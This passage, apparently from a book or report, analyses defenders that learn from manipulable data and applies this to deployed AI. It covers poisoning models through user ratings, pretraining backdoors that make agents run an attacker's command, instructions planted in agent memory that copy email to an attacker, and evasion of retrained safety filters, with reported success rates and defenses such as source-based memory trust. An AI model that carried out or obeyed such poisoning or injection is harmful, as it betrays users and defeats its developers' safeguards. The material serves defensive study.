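Whether randomizing helps often depends on how much the attacker loses by trying. An attacker who loses $a$ on each try and gains $g$ with probability $q$ will keep trying as long as $qg > a$. With no limit on tries, it will eventually succeed, however small $q$ is. A burglar who meets a guard may go to prison, so even a modest chance of meeting one can deter him, but a spammer loses almost nothing by sending a message again. A defender can sometimes limit tries, for example by locking an account after several failures, but this won't stop an attacker with thousands of accounts.

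The defender's random choice also has to stay hidden until the attacker has committed to a plan, and this can conflict with limiting the attacker's tries. If a mail provider picks a filter at random each morning and uses it all day, a spammer can test messages in the morning and send the successful ones in the afternoon. Picking a new filter at random for every message prevents this, but gives the spammer another chance each time they resend a message.

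Randomizing helps only if the defender has at least two good rules that fail against different manipulations. If one filter errs on 2% of ordinary mail and another errs on 10%, choosing between them with equal probability raises the error rate on ordinary mail from 2% to 6%, whether or not anyone attacks.

Finally, people have to believe the published probabilities. Under the graded rule in the score example, an applicant at 49 has a one-third chance of acceptance and no reason to raise their score to 50. If they suspect that the real rule is a cutoff of 50, they will raise it, and the defender will then accept them with probability 2/3. An applicant can't tell from a single decision whether the defender held a lottery. The defender therefore needs a long public record, an outside body that runs the draw, or noise that it can't remove.

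## When the defender gains by learning less

A defender that commits to a lottery gives up some accuracy to change how people behave. It can do the same by committing to ignore part of what it learns. Someone who faces no opponent, by contrast, never loses by looking at free evidence, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

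Suppose a clerk receives an attachment that is equally likely to be safe or malicious. Opening it gains 1 if it is safe and loses 3 if it is malicious, and deleting it gains nothing. With no further evidence, the clerk deletes it and gets 0. Now suppose the clerk can first run a free scan that is right 90% of the time. If the scan comes up clean, opening the attachment gains 0.6 on average. Otherwise, the clerk deletes it and gets 0. The scan comes up clean half the time, so the clerk gains 0.3 on average by using it.

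In general, let $P(H_i)$ be the probability of each possible state of the world, $u_{ij}$ the payoff of act $j$ in state $i$, and $E_k$ the possible results of a free observation. Good's theorem is

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The clerk picks the best act for each result on the left side, but one act for all results on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because the clerk could always choose the same act whatever the result.

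The theorem treats every probability and payoff as fixed, but an opponent who knows that the defender will look at the evidence can change them. If the opponent only disguises the evidence, a defender who understands the disguise loses at most the value of the evidence, since the defender can still ignore it. If the opponent also changes what it does to the defender, the defender can end up worse off than if the evidence had never existed.

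### An intruder who knows about the logs

Suppose an intruder has stolen one of a company's passwords. The company can use its server logs to identify the password, then cancel it to limit the damage. The intruder can either steal data quietly or steal it and then wipe the servers, including the logs. The table lists the company's payoff first.

| | Quiet theft | Theft, then wiped servers |
|---|---|---|
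| Ignore the logs | −2, 3 | −6, 2 |
| Use the logs | −1, 1 | −6, 2 |

For any fixed action by the intruder, using the logs never leaves the company worse off. But an intruder who expects the company to use them gains 1 from quiet theft and 2 from wiping the servers, so it wipes them and the company gets −6. If the company could convince the intruder that it ignores its logs, the intruder would steal quietly and the company would get −2. Free information therefore leaves the company 4 worse off. This loss comes entirely from the intruder knowing that the company uses its logs. If the company used them in secret, it would get −1, the best result in the table.

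Information keeps its value in a zero-sum game, even if the opponent knows the defender has it. In such a game, what matters to the defender is the best payoff it can guarantee. Let $S$ be the defender's possible strategies without the information and $S'$ its strategies with it. The larger set includes everything in $S$, because the defender can always act as if it knew nothing, so

$$\max_{s\in S'}\min_a u^d(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_{s\in S}\min_a u^d(s,a)$$

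An intruder who only wanted to hurt the company would wipe the servers whether or not the company used the logs, so using them would do no harm. This argument assumes that the defender uses the information well. A defender that takes poisoned data at face value can still end up worse off in any game.

Most opponents want something other than the defender's loss, and economists have found many situations where a decision-maker gains by relying less on the information available. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) reviews several. In work by Bond and Goldstein, for example, a policymaker watches market prices to decide whether to intervene. Traders anticipate this and trade differently, so the prices reveal less about whether intervention is needed. The policymaker may do better by committing to rely less on prices.

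### How much weight to give manipulable data

Frankel and Kartik's own model works out how far a defender should hold back. Each person has a true trait $\eta$, such as the quality of a website, and an ability to game the system, $\gamma$. The defender sees one number $x$ and assigns each person a score $Y = bx + b_0$, which it wants to be as close to $\eta$ as possible. People want high scores, so they raise $x$ in proportion to how much the rule rewards it:

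$$x = \eta + m\,b\,\gamma$$

Here $m$ measures how easy the data are to manipulate. If $b$ is zero, nobody manipulates the data, and $x$ reveals the trait exactly. As $b$ grows, a high $x$ increasingly reflects skill at manipulation.

The defender's expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\eta)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\eta(x)-\eta)^2\big]}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat\eta(x))^2\big]}_{\text{misallocation}}$$

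where $\hat\eta(x)$ is the best linear estimate of the trait from the manipulated data. Lost information is the error that would remain even if the defender used the data perfectly. Misallocation is the extra error from not using them perfectly.

Suppose $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and $m = 1$. With the best choice of $b_0$, the total loss is

$$(1-b)^2 + b^4$$

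The first term is the part of the trait that the rule fails to reward, and the second is the gaming that it rewards by mistake.

| Rule | Weight $b$ | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Retraining fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Trust the data fully | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

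Complete trust and complete refusal are equally bad here. Retraining removes most of the loss, and committing to a somewhat lower weight removes about 9% of the remaining loss.

At the fixed point the defender already makes the best use of its data, so lowering $b$ slightly adds very little misallocation, but it also reduces gaming, which makes the data noticeably better. For instance, lowering $b$ from 0.68 to 0.63 increases misallocation by 0.010 and reduces lost information by 0.034. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is always above zero and below every positive fixed point.

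It stays above zero because gaming in this model harms the defender only by spoiling the data. The intruder who wiped the servers did direct damage, so the company could be right to ignore the logs altogether.

Committing to a rule can help much more when the people with the worst traits are the keenest to cheat, as may be true of sellers who cut corners on their products and also buy fake reviews. In extreme cases, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, and the committed rule is almost perfect. The committed rule may even put more weight on the data than a defender unaware of manipulation would, so "using the data less" means using it less than retraining would suggest.

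The result depends on people differing in their ability to game. If everyone raised $x$ by the same amount, the defender could subtract it and lose nothing. The defender also gains nothing from commitment if the signals separate people fully, as when a qualification is so much easier for able people to get that only they get it. A defender that partly wants to reward gaming skill may need to reduce its weight on the data by less. With $m = 1$ and no correlation, it should put more weight on the data than the fixed point does once gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of what it is trying to match. A firm that tests its staff might be in this position, since the ability to prepare for a test may carry over to the job.

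Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules. In a 2020 presentation, they say that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but that linear ones are easier to verify and commit to. When a defender uses several kinds of data, they expect it to reduce the weight most on whatever is easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, should rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using this month.

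### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this approach on real people. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them by how they use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. One con artist used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's scoring rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The researchers couldn't legally lend money, so they built an app that paid people according to what it predicted about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. Participants had no reason to change their behavior in some weeks, while in others the app paid them for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behavior was to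 manipulate. They estimated that outgoing calls were about 14 times as hard to manipulate as outgoing texts, and that the most adept tenth of people found manipulation at least twice as easy as the least adept tenth did.

They then trained two kinds of rule. The standard rule used LASSO, a common method that picks the few features that predict best on past data. For the robust rule, they chose the weights by predicting how people would respond to them, as a Stackelberg leader does. The standard rule for predicting income took off 0.40 cents for each text a person sent. The robust rule took off 0.11 cents for each text sent and another 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, and it slightly reduced the reward for outgoing calls.

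In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a particular trait, such as a high income or a good score on an intelligence test. Some learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the app's formula and a calculator that showed how much each change would earn them. The table gives the typical error in payments (the root mean squared error) across all the traits.

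| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time kept the increase to 9.3%. Among people who saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, which is unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been due to chance.

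This is good evidence that a defender can predict manipulation well enough to benefit, a claim that until then had mostly been about models. It is weaker evidence about how much a lender would gain, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income among these participants, and they had only a week to respond to each formula, while someone who wants a loan can study the lender for months. Disclosure also still reduced accuracy, since the disclosed robust rule made larger errors than either hidden rule.

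A defender may get some of the benefit without such an elaborate experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviors. The guesses matched the measured costs only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. Yet in simulations they report in a 2026 appendix, a rule for income based on these guesses reduced the predicted error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 they got with the measured costs. The guesses made almost no difference for intelligence.

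### When people hide what they can do

The participants in Kenya tried to look better than they were, but people who expect the defender to use information against them try to look worse. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after targets that go up whenever someone beats them and never come down.

Suppose a worker has a ten-year job with a quota of 80 units a year. She can make up to 100, but would need at least 0.5 in pay to make up for the effort of each unit above 80. The firm pays her 1 for each unit above the quota, then raises the quota to whatever she produced, and she must meet it to keep the job. An extra unit in the first year earns her 1 once, but she then has to make it in all ten years, for which she would need 5. So she makes 80 a year until the last year, when there is no later quota to raise, and then makes 100.

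If each extra unit is worth 2 to the firm, it nets 20 in the last year and nothing before that. A firm that promised never to raise the quota would get 100 units every year and net 20 a year, or 200 over the ten years. It would learn in the first year exactly what she can do, but its promise would keep it from using that knowledge in the next nine.

In the guard game, the attacker who pretended to value both targets equally was hiding its preferences for the same reason. Customers also hide their preferences when a shop sets prices by their past purchases, since buying eagerly now may raise the prices they pay later. Frankel and Kartik describe a model by Bonatti and Cisternas in which firms see only a summary of each customer's history. The firms learn more about their customers, and earn more, if the summary gives recent purchases less weight than would be best for prediction.

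The ratchet is more damaging than ordinary gaming because the defender loses the behavior it wants as well as the data. The firm doesn't get the extra units and doesn't learn that the worker could make them.

### When to refuse altogether

Let $G$ be the payoff a defender can guarantee without any data. Let $H$ be what it gets by learning from opponents who don't manipulate, and $D$ what it gets by learning from those who do. If a share $p$ of opponents manipulate and $D$ is below $H$, learning pays as long as

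$$(1-p)H + pD > G, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < \frac{H-G}{H-D}$$

In the earlier patrol game, the attacker could strike at random to seem careless. The defender can guarantee itself about −15.2 without learning. It gets 10 by learning from an attacker who behaves naturally, and −20 by learning from one who later drops the pretense. It should therefore learn unless the probability $p$ that an attacker is pretending exceeds 84%. The case for learning is strong if the data come from many poachers who have never thought about the rangers' model. But if the data come from one attacker who knows how the defender learns and can gain 10 instead of 1 by lying, $p$ is close to 1 and the defender should refuse to learn.

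The defender has the clearest reason to refuse to learn when the attacker can imitate any type, because then no observation rules out any type. In ordinary security games, such an attacker's best lie leads the defender to play its maximin strategy, which the defender could have played without any data. If the defender knows enough to rule out some lies, a policy that discourages imitation may do better than refusing to learn.

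The value of learning also depends on how much of the signal the opponent controls. Frankel and Kartik's data always contain the true trait, however much gaming obscures it. If manipulation were ten times as easy as in the example ($m = 10$), the best weight would fall from 0.59 to 0.16 and the loss would be 0.77. At $m = 100$, the best weight would be 0.04 and the loss 0.95, compared with 1 for ignoring the data. The weight never reaches zero, but at $m = 100$ the data reduce the defender's loss by only 0.05. If collecting and checking the data costs more than that, the defender should stop doing so.

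If the guarantee is nearly as good as the best informed decision, the defender has little to gain by learning, and even honest data may not be worth the risk. With $G = 9$, $H = 10$ and $D = 0$, learning is no better than the guarantee once 10% of opponents manipulate the data.

### What refusing costs

A defender that stops learning also stops noticing new attacks. Suppose a mail filter misclassifies 5% of messages if it is retrained every week. If it is frozen instead, its error starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each week. Poisoning raises the retrained filter's error to 35% for a week, until somebody restores an old copy. Over ten weeks the frozen filter's error averages 9.5%, so freezing is better only if poisoning would succeed in more than about one week in seven. Over twenty weeks, poisoning would have to succeed in almost one week in three. Freezing therefore makes more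 sense as a temporary measure during an attack than as a permanent one, unless the mail the filter receives hardly changes.

Distrust can also be a mistake. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers chose policies after seeing the prices in a market that forecasts events. When the market contained manipulators, the managers underused the information in the prices. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse policies even when nobody was manipulating. An attacker might therefore do damage with little effort by spreading rumors that it has poisoned a defender's data.

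A defender can often learn from only some of the data. A mail provider could retrain only on mail from accounts it has known for years and have staff read the other mail for signs of new tricks. The filter would adapt more slowly, but a spammer with new accounts could not directly influence its training.

### Making the restraint believable

Once the opponent has acted, each of these defenders is tempted to use the information it gained by ignoring. After the intruder has chosen quiet theft, the company gains by opening the logs. After people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their data gives 0.74. The firm that knows its worker can make 100 units would like to demand all 100. If the opponent expects the defender to give in, it will act as if the defender already had.

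A defender's promise to ignore data is most convincing when the defender doesn't have the data. A company that never records a detail, or deletes it automatically within hours, can't be tempted to use it later. Noise that the defender can't remove, as in Braverman and Garg's proposal, works on the same principle. But a defender that deletes its logs can't consult them in an emergency, and outsiders may have no way to check that it deleted them.

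Disclosure rules can provide that check. In *Data Regulation in Credit Markets*, Rajan and Xiong (2024) model a lender that can collect any amount of data about borrowers' online lives for free. The better its data, the better the terms it offers to people who look creditworthy, and the more a risky borrower gains by faking. If borrowers can see how much data the lender collects, it may choose to collect less, because this reduces faking and improves its decisions. If they can't, it collects everything, because more data always helps it, whatever borrowers believe. A law that requires the lender to disclose its data collection can therefore raise its profits. Rajan and Xiong also find that a legal cap on data can hurt both sides if it is too strict. These results come from a model with one lender and haven't had a test like the one in Kenya.

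Competition makes it harder for a bank to deliberately underuse credit data, because it would be at a disadvantage to banks that don't. Colleges that use lotteries would face the same problem. Frankel and Kartik expect such markets to settle at the fixed point, and suggest that a government could improve accuracy by intervening. A large search engine can underuse data more easily, because websites tune themselves specifically to its rule.

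If the people a defender judges don't believe it will hold back from making full use of their data, holding back only increases its loss. Suppose the defender uses a weight of 0.59 in Frankel and Kartik's example, but people expect it to return to 0.68 and game the data accordingly. Its loss is then 0.33, slightly more than the 0.32 it would have had by retraining.

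## AI systems that keep updating after release

Companies usually keep changing an AI model after they release it. They may train it further on users' ratings, let it save notes for later conversations, or retrain the filters that screen what users send. They may also run an automated network defender that keeps learning from intrusions. All of these updates use data from people the company can't vet, and some of those people gain if the system learns the wrong thing.

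Zrnic and colleagues showed that the side that adapts more slowly leads the game. The table applies their result to each kind of update. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or running commands.

| What changes | What an attacker controls | When the change comes | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, through users' ratings | Prompts and ratings, but not the wording of the answers | At the next training run | The company, because the model stays the same between runs |
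| An agent's memory | Text in pages, emails and documents the agent reads | By the end of the session | The attacker, because the agent adapts at once to whatever the attacker has planted |
| A safety filter | The attacks the company sees | Once the company has spotted and labeled new attacks | Usually the company, unless it retrains faster than attackers change their methods |
| A network defender | The activity that sets off alerts | Never if it learned only in simulation, constantly if it learns on the job | The company if the defender is fixed, a patient attacker if it keeps learning |

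Moving first helps the company only if it chose its training method with attackers in mind. Otherwise, it has just revealed its method to attackers, who can plan around it.

### False facts through ratings

Companies ask users to rate answers, then train the model to give more answers like the ones users liked. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe a common view that this carries little risk, because one user's ratings are far outnumbered by everyone else's and affect a model's tone rather than its knowledge. They tested it with an attacker who has an ordinary account and can write prompts and rate the answers, but can't write the answers.

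The researchers simulated the attack on open models with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the main tests, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 rated answers used for training. After training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The model did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so a company that relied on such a test would have missed the attack.

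The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. In Kloft and Laskov's running mean, honest points limited the drift by pulling the estimate back. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings don't have this effect because they concern other subjects, so they hardly change what the model has learned about the attacker's subject.

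The attack was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings in total, the model answered questions about the false facts from its earlier training. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the model repeated the false facts 16% of the time. But in 60% of open-ended tasks, it wrote code with a security flaw that the attacker had favored. A model can already write both safe and unsafe code, so the ratings only have to make unsafe code more likely.

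Hillel and colleagues report comparable effects with a second training method, but their figures for it are much lower, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. They also couldn't test whatever checks commercial providers run on ratings.

Ratings can mislead even when nobody plans an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. Training on that praise would encourage the model to break those rules again.

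### How few documents it takes

Companies also replace their models with new ones trained on fresh text, most of it from the web. An attacker who publishes poisoned text has to wait for the next model, but may not need to publish much. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a trigger. In this case, the models learned to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 of these documents, but 100 were too few.

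The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that ten poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,000 succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed within a percentage point.

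The figure of 250 won't hold everywhere. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and changes during training. Souly and colleagues also left out the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put their models through that later training using only clean data. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent run the attacker's command on the user's computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the original training text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test prompts. The figure was 52% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 0.6 billion. These results used a trigger that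 can occur naturally in a user's request. With a trigger that the attacker has to plant, the largest model's figure was 10.5%.

This attack used 100 million poisoned tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.1% of the 100 billion in the training text, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and the attack still worked occasionally. So there is strong evidence that a few hundred documents can cause a simple fault in a raw model, but much weaker evidence that they can make a finished agent do something harmful.

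An attacker also has to get the poison into the training text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attempt to comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of doing so. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training text would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages.

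In Graf and colleagues' tests, later training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor attack grew stronger with model size. The attacks' different aims may explain this. Graf and colleagues measured a general preference for one company over another, which ordinary training can dilute. A backdoor stays unused until its trigger appears, so ordinary training rarely corrects it.

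### Planted memories

Many agents keep notes from one session and look them up in later ones. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that tried to plant such notes, for example by telling an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 real businesses and were typically placed behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. Microsoft says the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't measure it.

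In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long a single planted instruction keeps affecting an agent. They put the instruction in something the agent read in its first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks without interfering again. The table shows results for five memory systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, over 93 task sequences.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, standard instruction | Later tasks affected, tuned instruction | Sequences affected at least once, tuned instruction |
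|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 67% |

An automated search produced the tuned instructions, using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs. The difference between the columns therefore suggests how much an attacker gains by knowing how the defender learns. The gain was 31 percentage points for Letta and less than 2 for Graphiti. In one run, Graphiti stored the planted instruction word for word, but the facts it later retrieved did not include it.

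Legitimate data protect a memory better than they protect a trained model, because the agent retrieves only a limited number of notes and legitimate ones can displace planted ones. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations and then mixed different kinds of task, the planted instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a similar effect in an agent that answers questions about hospital records. In a test with only one pair of patients, an attack that made the agent return the wrong patient's data succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty and 7% when it held six legitimate records. A low rate per task can still add up, since the agent with Memora carried out the planted instruction at least once in 45% of the long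 sequences.

An agent that stores a planted instruction may not act on it. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 model versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in October 2026, using an instruction to copy outgoing email to the attacker. Seven of them sent the attacker a message in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more did so less often. Anthropic's larger models mostly didn't store the instruction. Three other models leaked nothing in 40 runs each when the task asked only for a draft, but when Leong asked them to send the email, they leaked it in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs. The tools were simulated, and two of the three documents available to the agent were malicious, so these rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed.

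### Judging a memory by its source

Leong also tested six defenses on nine open models, and five had little effect. Filters on the user's messages missed the planted instruction because it arrived in a document. With security rules added to the agent's instructions, 78% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the agent's tool for recalling memories stopped the attack on eight of the nine models. In further tests, though, some models found the instruction again in the original documents, and the attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

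*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a defense that records which channel each memory came through when the agent saves it. Anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted, and it can't lead to a payment, a change of settings or a transfer of data unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that particular action. Louck argues that a defense shouldn't judge a memory by its content or recorded history, because an attacker can make both look harmless. For example, the agent may summarize a malicious web page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text, or several planted notes may seem to confirm each other.

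In Louck's benchmark of eight leading models, disguised memories succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing kinds of defense. They never succeeded against the source rule, even when the attacker knew about it, and legitimate tasks still worked. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) likewise finds that attackers can manipulate trust scores based on content, and that limiting trust in a memory according to its source resists poisoning.

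The rule depends on correct labels, so an attacker who takes over a trusted tool can partly get around it. It also doesn't stop untrusted memories from slanting ordinary answers, which was the only aim of the companies in Microsoft's report.

*MemPoison* (2026) finds that no single kind of defense works at every stage, from saving a memory to acting on it. Saving less is an easy first step. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), an agent with cautious rules about what to save was much harder to poison than one that saved more freely, though the comparison used only one underlying model.

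Screening also has drawbacks for honest users. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defenses on ordinary conversations with no attacks. One defense, which had a model judge each memory before the agent used it, withheld at least one memory on 15% of questions. An audit of 50 sampled decisions found that the content justified only 2. Accuracy didn't measurably change, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Running all four defenses together increased token use by 4.5%. Other detectors have done more harm. Bhowmik cites a prompt-injection detector whose false alarms cut a model's success on ordinary tasks from 69% to 41.5%.

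### Retrained safety filters

A safety filter that learns from observed attacks has the same weakness as a spam filter, since its training covers only what attackers have already tried. One of Leong's defenses was a small classifier built from 60 examples. It labeled all 12 held-out test examples correctly but didn't flag the planted document, which looked like an ordinary compliance memo. Three leading models flagged the document when Leong used them as judges, so a more capable filter can recognize an attack that a small one misses.

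It is less clear how well a filter holds up if the company retrains it after every successful attack. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defenses they tested, but those defenses didn't change during the attack. Lowd and Meek left the same question open for spam filters 20 years earlier.

A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an attacker needs $a$ hours to find a way past the current filter, and the company needs $d$ hours to notice the attack and retrain. The attacker then has a working method for a share of the time equal to

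$$\frac{d}{a+d}$$

If $a$ is 4 and $d$ is 24, that share is 86%. Retraining within an hour lowers it to 20%, but if AI tools also cut the attacker's search to one hour, the share rises to 50%. The company gains only if it speeds up relative to the attacker. The calculation assumes that each retraining closes one gap without reopening another, which wasn't true of Dalvi and colleagues' filter when both sides kept adapting.

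Fast retraining also gives attackers more influence over what the filter learns. For example, an attacker could fill harmful requests with words that nurses use until the filter started blocking nurses. This would resemble the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. A company that retrains within an hour has little time to notice that its new filter is blocking legitimate users.

### Automated network defenders

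*Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) studies a very simple automated defender that shuts a network down when the number of alerts reaches a limit. An attacker that could see the count stopped just before the limit and kept everything it had taken. An attacker that knew nothing about the alerts had to guess when to stop, and did much worse.

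In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) trained defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. A ransomware attacker won by taking over more than 80% of a simulated network of 50 machines. One defender trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw, and a second trained against an attacker that could see only the machines it held and their neighbors. After 3,000 practice games each, the first defender did worse on average. It chose the most expensive response, resetting a machine, 42% of the time, compared with 33% for the second.

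Galinkin and colleagues call this loss the "price of pessimism", but part of it probably comes from the training method. Their defender doesn't seem to have found its maximin strategy, because it stopped exploring ways to win and learned only to lose by less.

Both defenders had finished learning before the final tests, so an attacker with a copy of either could have practiced against it. If a defender kept learning on a live network, an intruder could instead set off harmless alarms for weeks until the defender learned to ignore them.

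In 2024, Galinkin and colleagues expected attackers to remain human for the foreseeable future. Roh and colleagues report that criminals were using ARTEX by late August 2026, so that expectation is already out of date. An AI attacker may be able to study a network much faster than a person could, which would make training against a well-informed attacker less pessimistic now than it was in 2024. Neither of Galinkin and colleagues' studies tested a defender against such an attacker.

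### The cost of standing still

A company can avoid this kind of poisoning by not updating its systems, but attackers will keep changing their methods. An agent with a frozen memory would also lose much of its usefulness, since memory lets it reuse facts and preferences from earlier sessions, as Yang and colleagues explain.

A detector that is no longer updated can recognize the hundredth copy of an old attack as well as the first. If attackers mostly repeat known methods, only faster and more often, a company gains more by responding quickly and fixing known weaknesses than by constantly retraining its detector. Retraining becomes more urgent if attackers start to produce new kinds of attack.

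In the earlier example of a mail filter frozen for ten weeks, freezing was worthwhile only if poisoning would otherwise succeed in more than about 14% of weeks. If new tricks made the frozen filter's error rise twice as fast, that threshold would be 30%.

### Whether the theory's assumptions hold

Most theoretical results on learning defenders come from simpler settings than a deployed AI model. The table lists their assumptions and how well these fit deployed models.

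| Result | Main assumptions | Fit with deployed AI |
|---|---|---|
| The defender gains by committing to the best rule | It knows the attacker's payoffs, and the attacker believes the commitment | Partial |
| The slower side leads | One side adapts much more slowly than the other | Good for memory and model releases, doubtful for filters |
| A policy can make lying unprofitable | The defender can list the attacker types, and attackers keep up their pretense | Poor |
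| A defender with no swap regret resists steering | It has a limited set of actions and learns what each would have earned | Poor for training a language model, better for choosing among a few filters |
| Honest data limit the drift | Honest data pull against the attacker's data | Poor for ratings and training text, partial for memory |
| Randomizing deters attacks | Failed attempts are costly, and the draw stays hidden | Poor where accounts are cheap |
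| The defender gains by relying less on manipulable data | It sticks to the lower weight, and people believe it will | Good only if it can't quietly go back |

Companies often know roughly what attackers want. The businesses in Microsoft's report wanted recommendations, and ransomware gangs want money. Computing the best commitment requires more detail, such as how much more a gang would gain from one machine than from another. Someone who plants a backdoor may not even have decided how to use it, and Hu and colleagues' attacker could still change what the command did after the model was released. Louck's source rule doesn't need this information because, like a maximin strategy, it limits the damage whatever the attacker wants.

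The speed gap between defenders and attackers is shrinking where AI carries out the attacks. If a company retrains its filter in hours and an attacker's agent finds a new method in hours, neither side is clearly slower, and Zrnic and colleagues' results don't establish which one leads.

A company can make some commitments easy to check. If it lets people download a model, for example, anyone can compare two copies and see whether the model has changed. Users of a model that runs on a company's servers see only its answers, and the company can update it without telling them, so Leong limits the results for such models to the period of the tests. An outside auditor could confirm that a company keeps its promise not to train on certain data, but users would have to trust the auditor.

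A list of attacker types is hard to keep complete. The attackers in Microsoft's report were ordinary businesses, some using free tools made for such attacks, and a list of only criminals and spies would have left them out. Attackers can also open a new account whenever they want to stop pretending, so the defender may never learn that two accounts with very different behavior belong to the same person.

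### Design choices

Releasing fixed versions of a model gives the company time to look for poison. As Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned data first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. This presumably helps, but none of these poisoning experiments tested whether an inspector would find a backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal one, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

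Delaying an update also gives the company a chance to catch manipulation of ratings and filters. It could hold new ratings for a few weeks, train a trial copy of the model on them, and look for changed answers on subjects where the facts have stayed the same. This is also an inference. In direct tests of screening for memory, small classifiers failed, leading models did better as judges, and honest users lost some legitimate memories.

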